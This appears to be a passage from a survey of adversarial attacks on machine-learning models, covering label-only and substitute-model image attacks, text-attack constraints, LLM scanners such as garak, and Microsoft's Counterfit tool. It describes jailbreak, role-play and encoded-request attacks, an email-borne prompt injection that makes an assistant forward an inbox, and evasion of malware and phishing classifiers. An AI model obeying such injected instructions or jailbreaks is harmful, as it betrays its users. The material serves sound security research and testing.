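HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it learns from the moves that the Boundary Attack would discard. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe a cycle with three parts:

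1. *Find the boundary.* Take an image with the wrong label and try the point halfway between it and the original. If the label there is still wrong, continue from that point; if not, try a point further back. Repeating this brings the image very close to the boundary.
2. *Estimate a direction.* Make many copies of the image, each with a tiny random change u, and query them all. Count +1 for every copy with a wrong label and −1 for the rest. Multiply each u by its +1 or −1 and take the average.
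3. *Take a step.* Move the image in this direction. If the label becomes correct, halve the step until it is wrong again. Then return to part 1.

In symbols, the direction is approximately

(1/B) · [φ(x + δu₁)·u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_B)·u_B]

where B is the number of copies, δ is the size of the random changes, and φ is +1 or −1. This is much like the estimate in SPSA, with a yes-or-no answer in place of the change in score. It works only near the boundary, since anywhere else all the copies would get the same label. The authors began with 100 copies and used more in later cycles.

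The table compares the two attacks after the same number of queries. It shows the median distance between the altered image and the original, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. A smaller distance is better for the attacker, and any wrong label counts as a success.

| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
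| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Forcing a particular label was harder, and HopSkipJump could not match the white-box attacks at this on ImageNet even with 25,000 queries.

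An attack is more practical when it needs fewer queries. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 1,000 queries would take about half a minute and 1.2 million about 11 hours. A service might also notice a long series of nearly identical images and block the sender. Researchers have continued to reduce the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports better results than four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

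### Substitute models and transfer

All these black-box attacks query the target again for every new image. An attacker can instead build a copy of the target (a substitute model), attack the copy with gradients, and send the resulting images to the target. This method relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could do this without the target's weights, scores or training data. They used the target only to label images:

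1. Collect a small set of suitable images. For a digit classifier, they used 150 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled images.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to make a new version of each image, changed in the direction that affects the substitute's answer most. Add these to the set.
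5. Repeat from step 2. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.
6. Run FGSM on the finished substitute and send the altered images to the real target.

The new images in step 4 help the substitute learn the target's boundaries. When the team used random noise instead, the substitute did not learn them.

Their first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained models on data its customers uploaded. The researchers supplied the MNIST training images, but MetaMind chose the model and did not reveal it. The classifier was 94.97% accurate on ordinary digits. It misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute whose training began with MNIST images, and 78.72% of those made with the substitute whose training began with the trackpad drawings. The trackpad substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary digits,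 so a substitute can be useful to an attacker without being a good classifier.

The team repeated the experiment with digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services, using 800 queries to train a simple substitute for each. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. Each test used 10,000 altered images, and making them required no further queries. HopSkipJump would have needed hundreds or thousands of queries per image.

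However, these conditions were easy for an attacker, because digits are simple images and the researchers let each pixel change by up to 30% of the range from black to white. Chen, Zhang and colleagues objected that the method had worked only on small networks and would be hard to extend to ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues noted that adversarial examples do not always transfer, especially when the attacker wants a particular label.

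Later attacks combined substitutes with a few queries to the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 existing image classifiers as substitutes and changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91% of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The 2018 example from Ilyas and colleagues took an estimated 20,000 queries, but it had to produce a specific label, whereas any new top label counted as success in the 2022 attack.

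Transfer attacks are also a poor way to prove that a defence works. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans up images before classifying them and had won a 2017 competition. Its accuracy was 75% on adversarial examples made for the undefended model, but 0% under a white-box attack on the complete system.

### How the libraries represented access

Foolbox sorted its attacks by what they needed from the model. Gradient-based attacks included FGSM and DeepFool. Score-based attacks included one that turned single pixels black or white and another that searched for the pixels with the greatest effect on the correct label's probability. Decision-based attacks, which needed only the label, included the Boundary Attack and simple tests such as blurring the image or adding noise. Rauber and colleagues warned that one score-based attack, which estimated gradients numerically, was suitable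 only for small inputs.

Foolbox also had a CompositeModel, which took predictions from one model and gradients from another. A researcher could use it for a transfer attack, taking predictions from the target and gradients from a substitute. It also made gradient attacks possible on a model with no usable gradient of its own. To attack the JPEG defence, for example, a researcher could take gradients from the same classifier without the compression.

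ART represents black-box access with a class called BlackBoxClassifier. The user writes a function that takes an input and returns a prediction, and the attack code calls this function to query the model, which can run anywhere. In the *ART BlackBox Classifier* demonstration, the function sends a handwritten digit to a model on IBM's Watson Machine Learning service and converts the reply into a label. The HopSkipJump attack then alters the digit using only these labels. To attack another company's classifier, the user would only have to write a different function.

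Tools that attack a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, are therefore older than LLM scanners. CleverHans had code for the substitute attack by 2017, and Foolbox added the Boundary Attack soon afterwards. By 2019, both libraries included HopSkipJump, which Counterfit later offered to security staff. LLM scanners reach their targets similarly. But BlackBoxClassifier also needs the user to specify the model's number of labels (ten, for the digits), and a model that generates text has no such number.

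## What counts as a successful attack on a classifier and on a language model

Two more of the ideas built into the older tools are that an attack makes a small change to a legitimate input, and that a program can test whether it worked. Both come from the definition of an adversarial example, which has four conditions:

1. There is an original input with a known correct label.
2. The change to it is small.
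3. The correct label is still the same after the change.
4. The model's output for the changed input is wrong.

The film review in which "Spotless" replaced "Perfect" meets all four: a reader would still call it positive, but the classifier calls it negative.

A program that attacks images can check the second and fourth conditions but not the third, so researchers rely on limiting how much the image changes to keep its correct label the same.

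### Measuring a small change to an image

The limit depends on how the researcher measures distance. Take an image of only four pixels, with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two possible perturbations:

A = (0, +0.3, 0, −0.4)

B = (+0.3, +0.3, −0.3, +0.3)

| Distance | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values change | 2 | 4 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.09) = 0.6 |
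| L∞ | The largest change to any one value | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Change A is smaller than change B by L0 and L2, but larger by L∞. An attacker limited to an L∞ distance of 0.35 may therefore use B but not A, while one limited to changing three pixels may use A but not B. For this reason, Rauber and colleagues asked Foolbox users to report both the distance and the test for success they had used.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that a typical limit lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. They describe withstanding such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A classifier that withstands them may still fail when someone tilts the picture.

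Two images can be a small distance apart and still have different correct labels. Adding a short bar to the top of a handwritten 1 makes it a 7, and may change only a dozen or so of the image's 784 pixels. The L0 distance is small, but a classifier that labels the new image "7" is correct.

### Small changes to text

The definition was already hard to apply to text before anyone attacked chatbots. A person may not notice a 3% change in brightness, but can see any change to a sentence. The usual way to measure a change to text is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace, but it does not help much. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes four edits and reverses the meaning, while turning "perfect" into "spotless" takes six and barely affects it. A limit of five edits would therefore allow the first change and reject the second.

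TextAttack therefore replaced a single distance with a set of constraints. Several of its creators explained the reasoning in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which sorted the constraints into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
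|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Garbling "compare" and writing "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect a change | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

An attacker may not need all four. A student who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered the file, and don't mind as long as they can read it.

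The constraint on meaning is meant to keep the correct label the same, and it usually does. Morris and colleagues give an exception in which a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" then keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" example, applies its constraints automatically. Morris and colleagues list three in their TextAttack version. The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one, the two words must be close in meaning, and the whole sentence must stay close to the original. The software measures closeness by representing each word or sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

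Ordinary word embeddings place "fast" close to "slow" because the two words appear in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that TextFooler and several other attacks use embeddings adjusted to push synonyms together and other related words apart. In effect, these attacks still limit a distance, but between meanings as another model represents them, so that model's errors about meaning carry over to the attack.

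### How often the changes failed human checks

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another attack that swaps in synonyms, kept to their own constraints. People compared the original and altered texts and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

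*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had also used human judges. Two native English speakers marked each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues objected to this kind of question because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct.

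A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It used the same search method but raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The targets were versions of BERT, a widely used text model, trained for five classification tasks. Two of the tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the team did not collect meaning ratings for those.

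| Texts | Meaning, original | Meaning, stricter | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check instead raised it only to 11.6%.

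Most of the original attack's successes depended on changes that the stricter rules did not allow. The lower rates still do not prove that the classifiers were robust. The strict limits probably exclude some harmless rewordings too, and the attack replaces only single words, so a full paraphrase might still fool the model.

The constraints also affected which attack looked better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its definition of success was looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's constraints, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the stricter ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

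### From wrong labels to wrong translations

With a classifier, a program can at least check the output easily. Rauber and colleagues gave Foolbox five tests for success, all of which use only the model's labels and scores. Suppose an altered photograph of a dog gets the scores cat 0.40, dog 0.35 and fox 0.25:

| Test | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The top label is not "dog" | Success |
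| Top-k misclassification | "Dog" is not among the top k labels, here with k = 2 | Failure |
| Original class probability | The score for "dog" is below a threshold, here 0.5 | Success |
| Targeted misclassification | The top label is the attacker's choice, here "fox" | Failure |
| Target class probability | The score for "fox" is above a threshold, here 0.2 | Success |

The same output passes three tests and fails two, but nobody can dispute any of the results.

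Translation models have no labels, so Morris and colleagues included two other tests in TextAttack. In one, an attack succeeds if the new translation shares no words with the original translation. In the other, the attack tries to make the BLEU score between the two translations as low as possible. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and researchers normally use it to compare a machine's translation with a human's.

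Both tests compare the new output with the model's earlier output, not with a correct translation. If the model first translates a German greeting as "Hello" and then translates a misspelled version as "Good day", the attack counts as a success because the outputs share no words, even though both are good translations.

Roth and colleagues describe an attack with the opposite problem. The attacker wanted an English-to-German translator to output "22°C". When the attacker changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F", the German translation gave the temperature as over 22°C. The change altered the sentence's meaning, so the correct translation changed too, and the example doesn't fit the usual definition. Yet anyone could tell that the output was wrong without seeing the original sentence. Roth and colleagues found no standard goals for attacks on models that turn one text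 into another.

### Five hard cases for the definition

The table applies the four conditions to five ways a language model can fail. For chatbots and assistants, "correct label" has to become "correct answer".

| Case | Original with a known correct answer | Small change | Correct answer unchanged | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks outright how to break into a house | No original | No change | Does not apply | Yes, if the model explains and the developer forbids it |
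| The user puts the same request into a role-play | The plain request, which the model should refuse | No | Debatable | Yes, if the explanation is usable |
| The user encodes the same request | The plain request, which the model should refuse | No | Yes | Yes, if the model decodes the request and explains |
| An email tells an assistant to forward the user's inbox | The email without the instruction, though many summaries would be correct | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the assistant forwards the inbox |
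| A model invents a software package when answering an innocent question | The question, though it has many correct answers | No change | Does not apply | Yes, if the package does not exist |

The plain request is not an adversarial example, because the user has not changed anything, but a scanner may still report the answer as a failure.

In the role-play, a refusal may no longer be the correct answer. A novelist could reasonably expect a scene in which an old burglar talks about his work, as long as the scene would not help anyone break in. Whether the model has failed then depends on how much practical detail it gives.

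An encoded request is almost the opposite of an adversarial image. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". Almost every character changes, but the meaning stays exactly the same because anyone can decode the text.

The email comes closest to the old definition. The attacker adds something to a legitimate input, the user still wants a summary, and anyone can check whether the assistant forwarded the inbox. The attacker may also have a reason to keep the change small. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note that a user attacking a chatbot doesn't need stealth, but an outsider who plants text for someone else's assistant may face stricter constraints.

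An invented package can cause harm without anyone attacking the model while it is answering. Garak's documentation explains that an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious packages under those names. Code that would have failed to run then runs and loads the attacker's software.

A wrong output is the only condition that can hold in all five cases. The requirement that a change be small therefore doesn't fit most attacks on language models, because there is often no original input to change and no reason to keep the change small. The success test is still useful, but it needs a new definition of "wrong".

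### Marking a free-text reply

A classifier's output is wrong if it differs from the correct label, while a chatbot's reply is usually wrong because it breaks someone's rules. Derczynski and colleagues call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous" and note that a failure in one setting may be acceptable in another. They conclude that an attack can take place only if someone has documented or otherwise knows what the application's builder intended. A training assistant for locksmiths should explain how to open a lock without a key, but a homework helper for children probably should not.

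The builder cannot judge each of thousands of replies, so a scanner uses simpler signs of failure. garak's detectors for DAN prompts search the reply for phrases such as "Developer Mode". A match suggests that the model has adopted the requested persona, but does not show that it said anything harmful.

Another of garak's detectors, MitigationBypass, searches for phrases that ChatGPT has typically used when refusing. If it finds none, it counts the attack as successful. A newer detector instead uses a small classifier, trained on about 19,900 artificial examples to tell refusals from other replies. Judging success is then a two-label classification problem again, but the scanner classifies the target's reply rather than the attacker's input.

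garak can also ask a second language model to judge the reply. It has separate detectors for whether the target refused and for whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. The second follows the rules of JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks, under which a reply that merely begins with "Sure" is safe.

These invented replies to the burglary request show how the tests would differ, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

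| Reply | No refusal phrase found | Judge looks for a refusal | Judge looks for harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure! Burglary has a long and colourful history." | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| A refusal in words that are not on the list | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Usable instructions | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

Even a perfect judge would give the first reply different results on the two questions, because they define success differently. Detector mistakes are a separate problem, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page explains how to measure them.

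### Where exact checks survive

Some failures can still be detected without judgement. For example, a tester can write a secret password into an application's instructions, tell the model never to reveal it, and then search each reply for the password. The tester knows the password in advance, just as they know the correct label of a photograph when testing a classifier.

garak's *prompt injection* guide uses the same principle. The probe tries to make the model output a particular string, and the detector searches for exactly that string. In a test of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about one reply in five to the most successful probe contained it. Other garak probes hide the instruction inside a document and again look for a chosen string in the reply. The string itself is harmless. It stands in for something worse, such as forwarding an inbox, and a model that will repeat a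 string might not take the more serious action.

An exact search can miss a partial leak. To test whether a model has revealed its hidden instructions, garak splits them into short, overlapping runs of characters and calculates the share that appears in the reply. Suppose the hidden text is "tulip42" and the runs are three characters long: tul, uli, lip, ip4 and p42. A reply that contains only "tulip" has three of the five, for a score of 0.6. Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as a leak.

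When a request is encoded, a tool can check exactly whether the model decoded it, which is a narrower question than whether the model complied. garak's encoding probes try to make the model output the decoded text, and a garak detector looks for that text in the reply. PyRIT has a scorer that works in a similar way. A reply that quoted the decoded request and then refused it would also count as a match.

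Invented packages are the clearest case, because public registries list the packages that exist. garak compares the package names in a model's code with saved copies of these registries. Its default list for Python dates from 31 October 2024, so a real package published since then would look invented. The detector also misses a name the model made up if someone had published a package under that name before the list was saved.

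AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that 236 of 240 replies from Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed this test. Some of the other four may have named packages newer than the list, which a reader can check by looking up the names.

### A wider definition or a different problem

One response to these difficulties is to widen the definition. Carlini and colleagues chose to study adversarial examples that cause harmful behaviour in general, and not only misclassification. They write Gen(X) for the text that a model generates from an input X, and isToxic for a test that recognises toxic text. If the model is never supposed to produce such text, X is a successful attack when

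isToxic(Gen(X)) is true.

If a model's replies to the same input vary, a successful attack must raise the probability of a toxic reply above a threshold. The definition doesn't require an original input, a limit on how much that input can be changed, or a correct label. It covers jailbreaks, although the team distinguishes the inputs it found by computer search, which often make no sense to a reader, from role-play and other tricks that people write by hand.

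The wider use of the term had a precedent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defined adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs to make a machine learning system produce erroneous outputs, with no mention of an original input or a small change to it.

The wider definition lets researchers reuse older methods. Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots that accept images as well as text. They started with an image of random noise and used the image attack PGD to make the chatbot begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack worked every time on all four versions they tested. They allowed changes of any size to the image and reported the sizes only to show how easy the attack was.

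Attacks through text were much less successful. The team tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, and let each change up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the team used the older model GPT-2 to build test cases in which a brute-force search had already found an input that worked. The better of the two attacks solved only 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness, just as the failure of a weak version of PGD had been poor evidence that image defences worked.

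However, this definition is only as reliable as the isToxic test. Carlini and colleagues searched for a chosen toxic word, a method they called "extremely simplistic". One reply from Vicuna contained swearing aimed at the user, followed by a claim to be kidding, and the test counted it as toxic.

Rando and colleagues argue that such gaps make attacks on language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, so the two positions do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

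They argue that researchers had to limit changes to images because whether a classifier's answer is wrong depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the answer, but nobody would call that an attack. The limit therefore had to keep the input essentially the same. A jailbreak is different because the developer wants the model never to produce certain text, whatever the input, so any prompt might be an attack and there is no natural limit on how it can change.

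Without a limit on which prompts are valid, the definition includes trivial attacks. For example, a user could ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the user wrote. The output would be harmful, but the test would reveal no meaningful new weakness. Rando and colleagues see no clear standard for which prompts should count as valid.

They also object to using language models as judges. A judge may count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, and attackers may be able to fool it. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses. Human judges do not fully solve the problem, because someone without expert knowledge cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

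Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view, including that researchers have chosen a harder problem and could make it easier again, for example by allowing an attacker to add only a fixed-length prefix. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be simpler to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to output the label "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot should never give anyone instructions for explosives. They reply that it is still hard to define what the model must never output, because a user can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions.

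The two papers are easier to reconcile for some failures than for others. The wider definition works well if the forbidden output is a password or a chosen string, because everyone can agree on whether the attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure it directly, for instance by checking whether an assistant sent an email. For harmful advice, the wider definition relies on the isToxic test for the hardest part, judging whether the output is harmful, and their criticism applies in full.

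Foolbox could measure how robust a classifier was by finding the smallest change that fooled it. An exact check such as a password test shows that a particular prompt worked, but gives no comparable distance between that prompt and a harmless one. For scientific understanding of these attacks, Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers work on narrower problems with formal definitions, as the field once did with small changes to images. They still see value in showing that an attack on a real system works when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it precisely.

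## Counterfit: classifier attacks packaged for security staff

By 2019 ART could attack a model on someone else's server, but users still had to write a Python program for each test. Security operators are more used to typing commands into a tool that already contains the attacks. On 3 May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line program that included attacks from ART and TextAttack.

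### From separate scripts to one tool

Will Pearce, who led the red team in Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, wrote Counterfit for his own work. In the podcast interview *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, he says he came from ordinary red teaming, where he broke into networks. At Microsoft he found that writing a new script for every attack took too long. The company's models accepted text, images, audio or tables of numbers, and most existing tools handled only one or two of these, so he wanted one tool instead of five.

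The name refers to an attack that he and his colleagues carried out before he joined Microsoft. Programmers "fit" a model when they train it, so to "counterfit" a model is to steal it. They had found a spam filter that put its score in the header of every email. They sent it a large public collection of emails, recorded the scores and trained their own model to imitate the filter. From the copy, they learned which words the filter treated as good or bad. Papernot and colleagues had already published this substitute-model method, but the code for it filled about 15 files and was hard to reuse.

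Counterfit's commands resemble those of Metasploit and PowerShell Empire, two tools that operators already knew. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made methods for breaking into computers. A tester picks one, sets its options and runs it. PowerShell Empire, which MITRE's *Empire* (2019) calls a "post-exploitation framework", lets an operator control computers after breaking in.

Microsoft expected operators to use Counterfit to attack individual models and to run regular scans of many models at once. Pearce compared these scans to the monthly checks in which companies scan their networks for weaknesses, fix what they find and scan again. Counterfit does not fix the weaknesses itself. When the interviewer asked how it would protect a model from theft, Pearce said that it wouldn't, because it was an offensive tool.

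### A session with Husky AI

Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* describes a complete session. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, had built Husky AI, a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a husky. He wanted it to classify a plush rabbit as a husky.

He began by wrapping the classifier as a target. Counterfit created a template in Python, and he filled in the details:

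| What Counterfit needed | What Rehberger supplied |
|---|---|
| Data type | Image |
| Location of the model | A file on the same computer |
| Input shape | 128 × 128 pixels, with three colour values each |
| Output classes | "husky" and "not_husky" |
| Sample inputs | 1,316 images, including the rabbit |
| Prediction function | Code that takes an image and returns a score for each class |

Husky AI returns only the probability that the picture shows a husky. Counterfit requires a score for every class, so the prediction function subtracts that probability from 1 to get the other score.

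The rest of the session consisted of short commands:

1. "Interact" selected Husky AI as the target.
2. "Predict" tested the wrapper on the rabbit. The scores were 0.02 for "husky" and 0.98 for "not_husky", so the classifier was right.
3. "Load" made ART's attacks available, and "use" selected HopSkipJump.
4. "Show options" listed the attack's settings, which "set" could change.
5. "Run" started the attack.

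By default, Counterfit measured the size of the change by L2 distance and ran HopSkipJump for 50 cycles, with 100 to 1,000 altered copies of the image in each. A full run would take at least 5,000 queries for one image. The number of queries hardly matters when the model is on the same computer, but Rehberger planned to later attack the web version of Husky AI, where every query would be a request to a server.

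The attack soon produced an adversarial example, and Counterfit saved the original and altered images. The change was easy to see, and Rehberger thought other settings would probably give a better result.

Counterfit also keeps a log of every input and output. Pearce says many machine learning systems recorded how people used them but kept no security logs. An organisation could attack its own model and study the log to learn how to recognise a real attack.

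Operators who only want to try the tool can skip most of the set-up because Microsoft's *Counterfit* repository includes ready-made targets, such as a classifier that detects credit card fraud. The repository's sample program loads this target, selects the HopSkipJump attack by name and runs it in a few lines.

### How much machine learning an operator still needed

Microsoft wrote that Counterfit hid the internal workings of models so that security staff could focus on the assessment. MITRE later made a stronger claim, that practitioners could use Arsenal, its plug-in based on Counterfit, without a deep background in machine learning. Pearce told security staff that the mathematics was done for them and "all you have to do is get your data in the right format".

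Rehberger's session supports the claim about mathematics. He never had to calculate a direction or find a decision boundary, and he could have switched to another ART attack by typing its name.

Getting the data into the right format was harder. A colour image is stored as numbers arranged by height, width and three colour channels, and programs differ on whether the channels come first or last. Counterfit's default was channels first, but Husky AI put them last. Rehberger had to change this setting, and he also looked into Counterfit's own code because of problems with the dimensions. Some of the ART attacks crashed, and he had not yet found out why. He knew the right input shape and what the output meant because he had built the classifier. An operator testing someone else's model would have to work these out or ask its developers.

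The operator also has to choose an attack that suits the data. According to the repository, HopSkipJump works on images and tables of numbers but not on text, so it can attack the sample digit classifier but not the one for film reviews. Choosing from the repository's lists still takes some judgement. The attacks for tables include "spatial transformation", which in ART rotates and shifts images and has no obvious equivalent for a credit card transaction.

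SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) describes a more serious difficulty. Its author, the security researcher Will Schroeder, used ART directly and read parts of Counterfit's source code, but did not run Counterfit. He was studying classifiers that detect obfuscated PowerShell scripts, which are disguised to make them hard to analyse, and wanted to change such a script so that a classifier would label it normal.

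The classifiers used 446 measurements of the script, not the script itself, so an attack such as HopSkipJump would return a new list of measurements. Someone would then have to write a script that has those measurements, runs and does the same job as the original, and such a script may not exist. Attacks on images don't need this step because the altered numbers are already the new image.

Schroeder first trained copies of the classifiers and attacked those. His altered scripts fooled the copies but not the original classifiers. He found a better approach by talking to Pearce and reading a version of Counterfit's code for attacking malware classifiers. In this approach, a programmer writes a set of edits that each leave the program working, and the algorithm chooses which to apply. The program should still run with any combination of them.

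Schroeder wrote his own edits and used Optuna, a general optimisation program, to choose among them. After 30 minutes he had a working script that was 23% longer than the original. The classifier gave it an obfuscation score of about 35, below the threshold of 50, and the script also fooled one of his two other classifiers. He took the method from Counterfit's code, but he had to supply his own knowledge of what the classifier measured and which edits were harmless.

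Pearce's team also included experienced data scientists and machine learning engineers, who had the formal training he lacked. Together, the accounts suggest that an operator could use Counterfit without understanding how an attack worked, but still had to understand the target's inputs and outputs. Working these out took some debugging for images and most of the effort for scripts and other programs.

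### The December 2021 update

The first release concentrated on evasion, or attacks that make a model give a wrong answer. Rehberger noticed that it left out FGSM and other white-box attacks, which need the model's weights. In December 2021 Microsoft added white-box attacks, as well as attacks that copy a model, reconstruct its training data, or infer facts about that data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. The new version could also test classifiers that read web pages or Windows programs. *secml-malware* (2021), which presents a library of attacks on Windows malware classifiers, mentions that its developers were already building their work into Counterfit.

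The update also added AugLy, a library of ordinary changes to images. The repository lists 31 of them, including blurring, cropping and adding an emoji. Unlike HopSkipJump, these changes do not search for a weakness. A classifier that fails on a cropped photograph may also fail for users who are not attacking it.

In the same announcement, Microsoft warned that relying too much on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice". It published a separate framework for assessing risks at every stage, from collecting data to running the finished system. Pearce had similarly said in the interview that the model is a small part of a larger system, and that ordinary security already covers much of the rest.

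He also found it hard to convince product teams that evasion mattered. A tester who steals a database of personal information has clearly shown a problem, but getting a classifier to label a dog as a cat is "a harder sell". One of his better examples was a system that read expense receipts, where changing the 2 to a 3 on a $20 receipt would earn the attacker $10.

### The evasion competition

Microsoft also promoted Counterfit through the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. It had sponsored the 2020 contest with the security companies CUJO AI, VMRay and MRG Effitas, according to its *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020). The 2021 contest ran from 6 August to 17 September. According to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021), attackers could try to get malicious programs past malware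 classifiers or fake web pages past phishing classifiers. In each track, the best entry that extended Counterfit would win a bonus prize.

The rules required an altered malicious program to behave exactly as before and an altered web page to look identical in a browser. These requirements replaced the limit on the size of changes, so contestants could rewrite as much of the underlying code as they liked. The organisers could check both requirements automatically, whereas image attacks have no such check for their assumption that the correct label has not changed.

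The phishing track had ten pages and seven classifiers, so the highest possible score was 70. Ties went to the contestant with fewer queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives the results for all nine contestants. The table shows the four with perfect scores and the one who came last.

| Place | Score out of 70 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
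| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

The winners used fewer than five queries for each success. HopSkipJump, with the settings from the Husky AI session, would have needed at least 5,000 queries to finish a single run. The last-place contestant made more than 300 times as many queries as the winners and fooled a classifier only three times.

The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, considered training copies of the classifiers, but another contestant had already reached the maximum score with 343 queries, and copying would have taken far more. The team relied instead on its experience with real phishing pages. A second Kaspersky team, in the malware track, tried a gradient attack. It trained its own neural network and changed the malicious files to fool that network, but five of the six contest classifiers still detected them. Kaspersky concluded that simple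 changes by people who knew the material had beaten the sophisticated academic methods.

The winners of the malware track succeeded 196 times out of a possible 300 (50 files against six classifiers). CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best defences were fooled by less than 0.2% of nearly 90,000 submissions. However, Kaspersky tried clean programs on the winning defence and found that it labelled most of them malicious. The organisers had required a false alarm rate below 1% on their own test files, but Kaspersky suspected that those files were too similar to the ones contestants had used for training.

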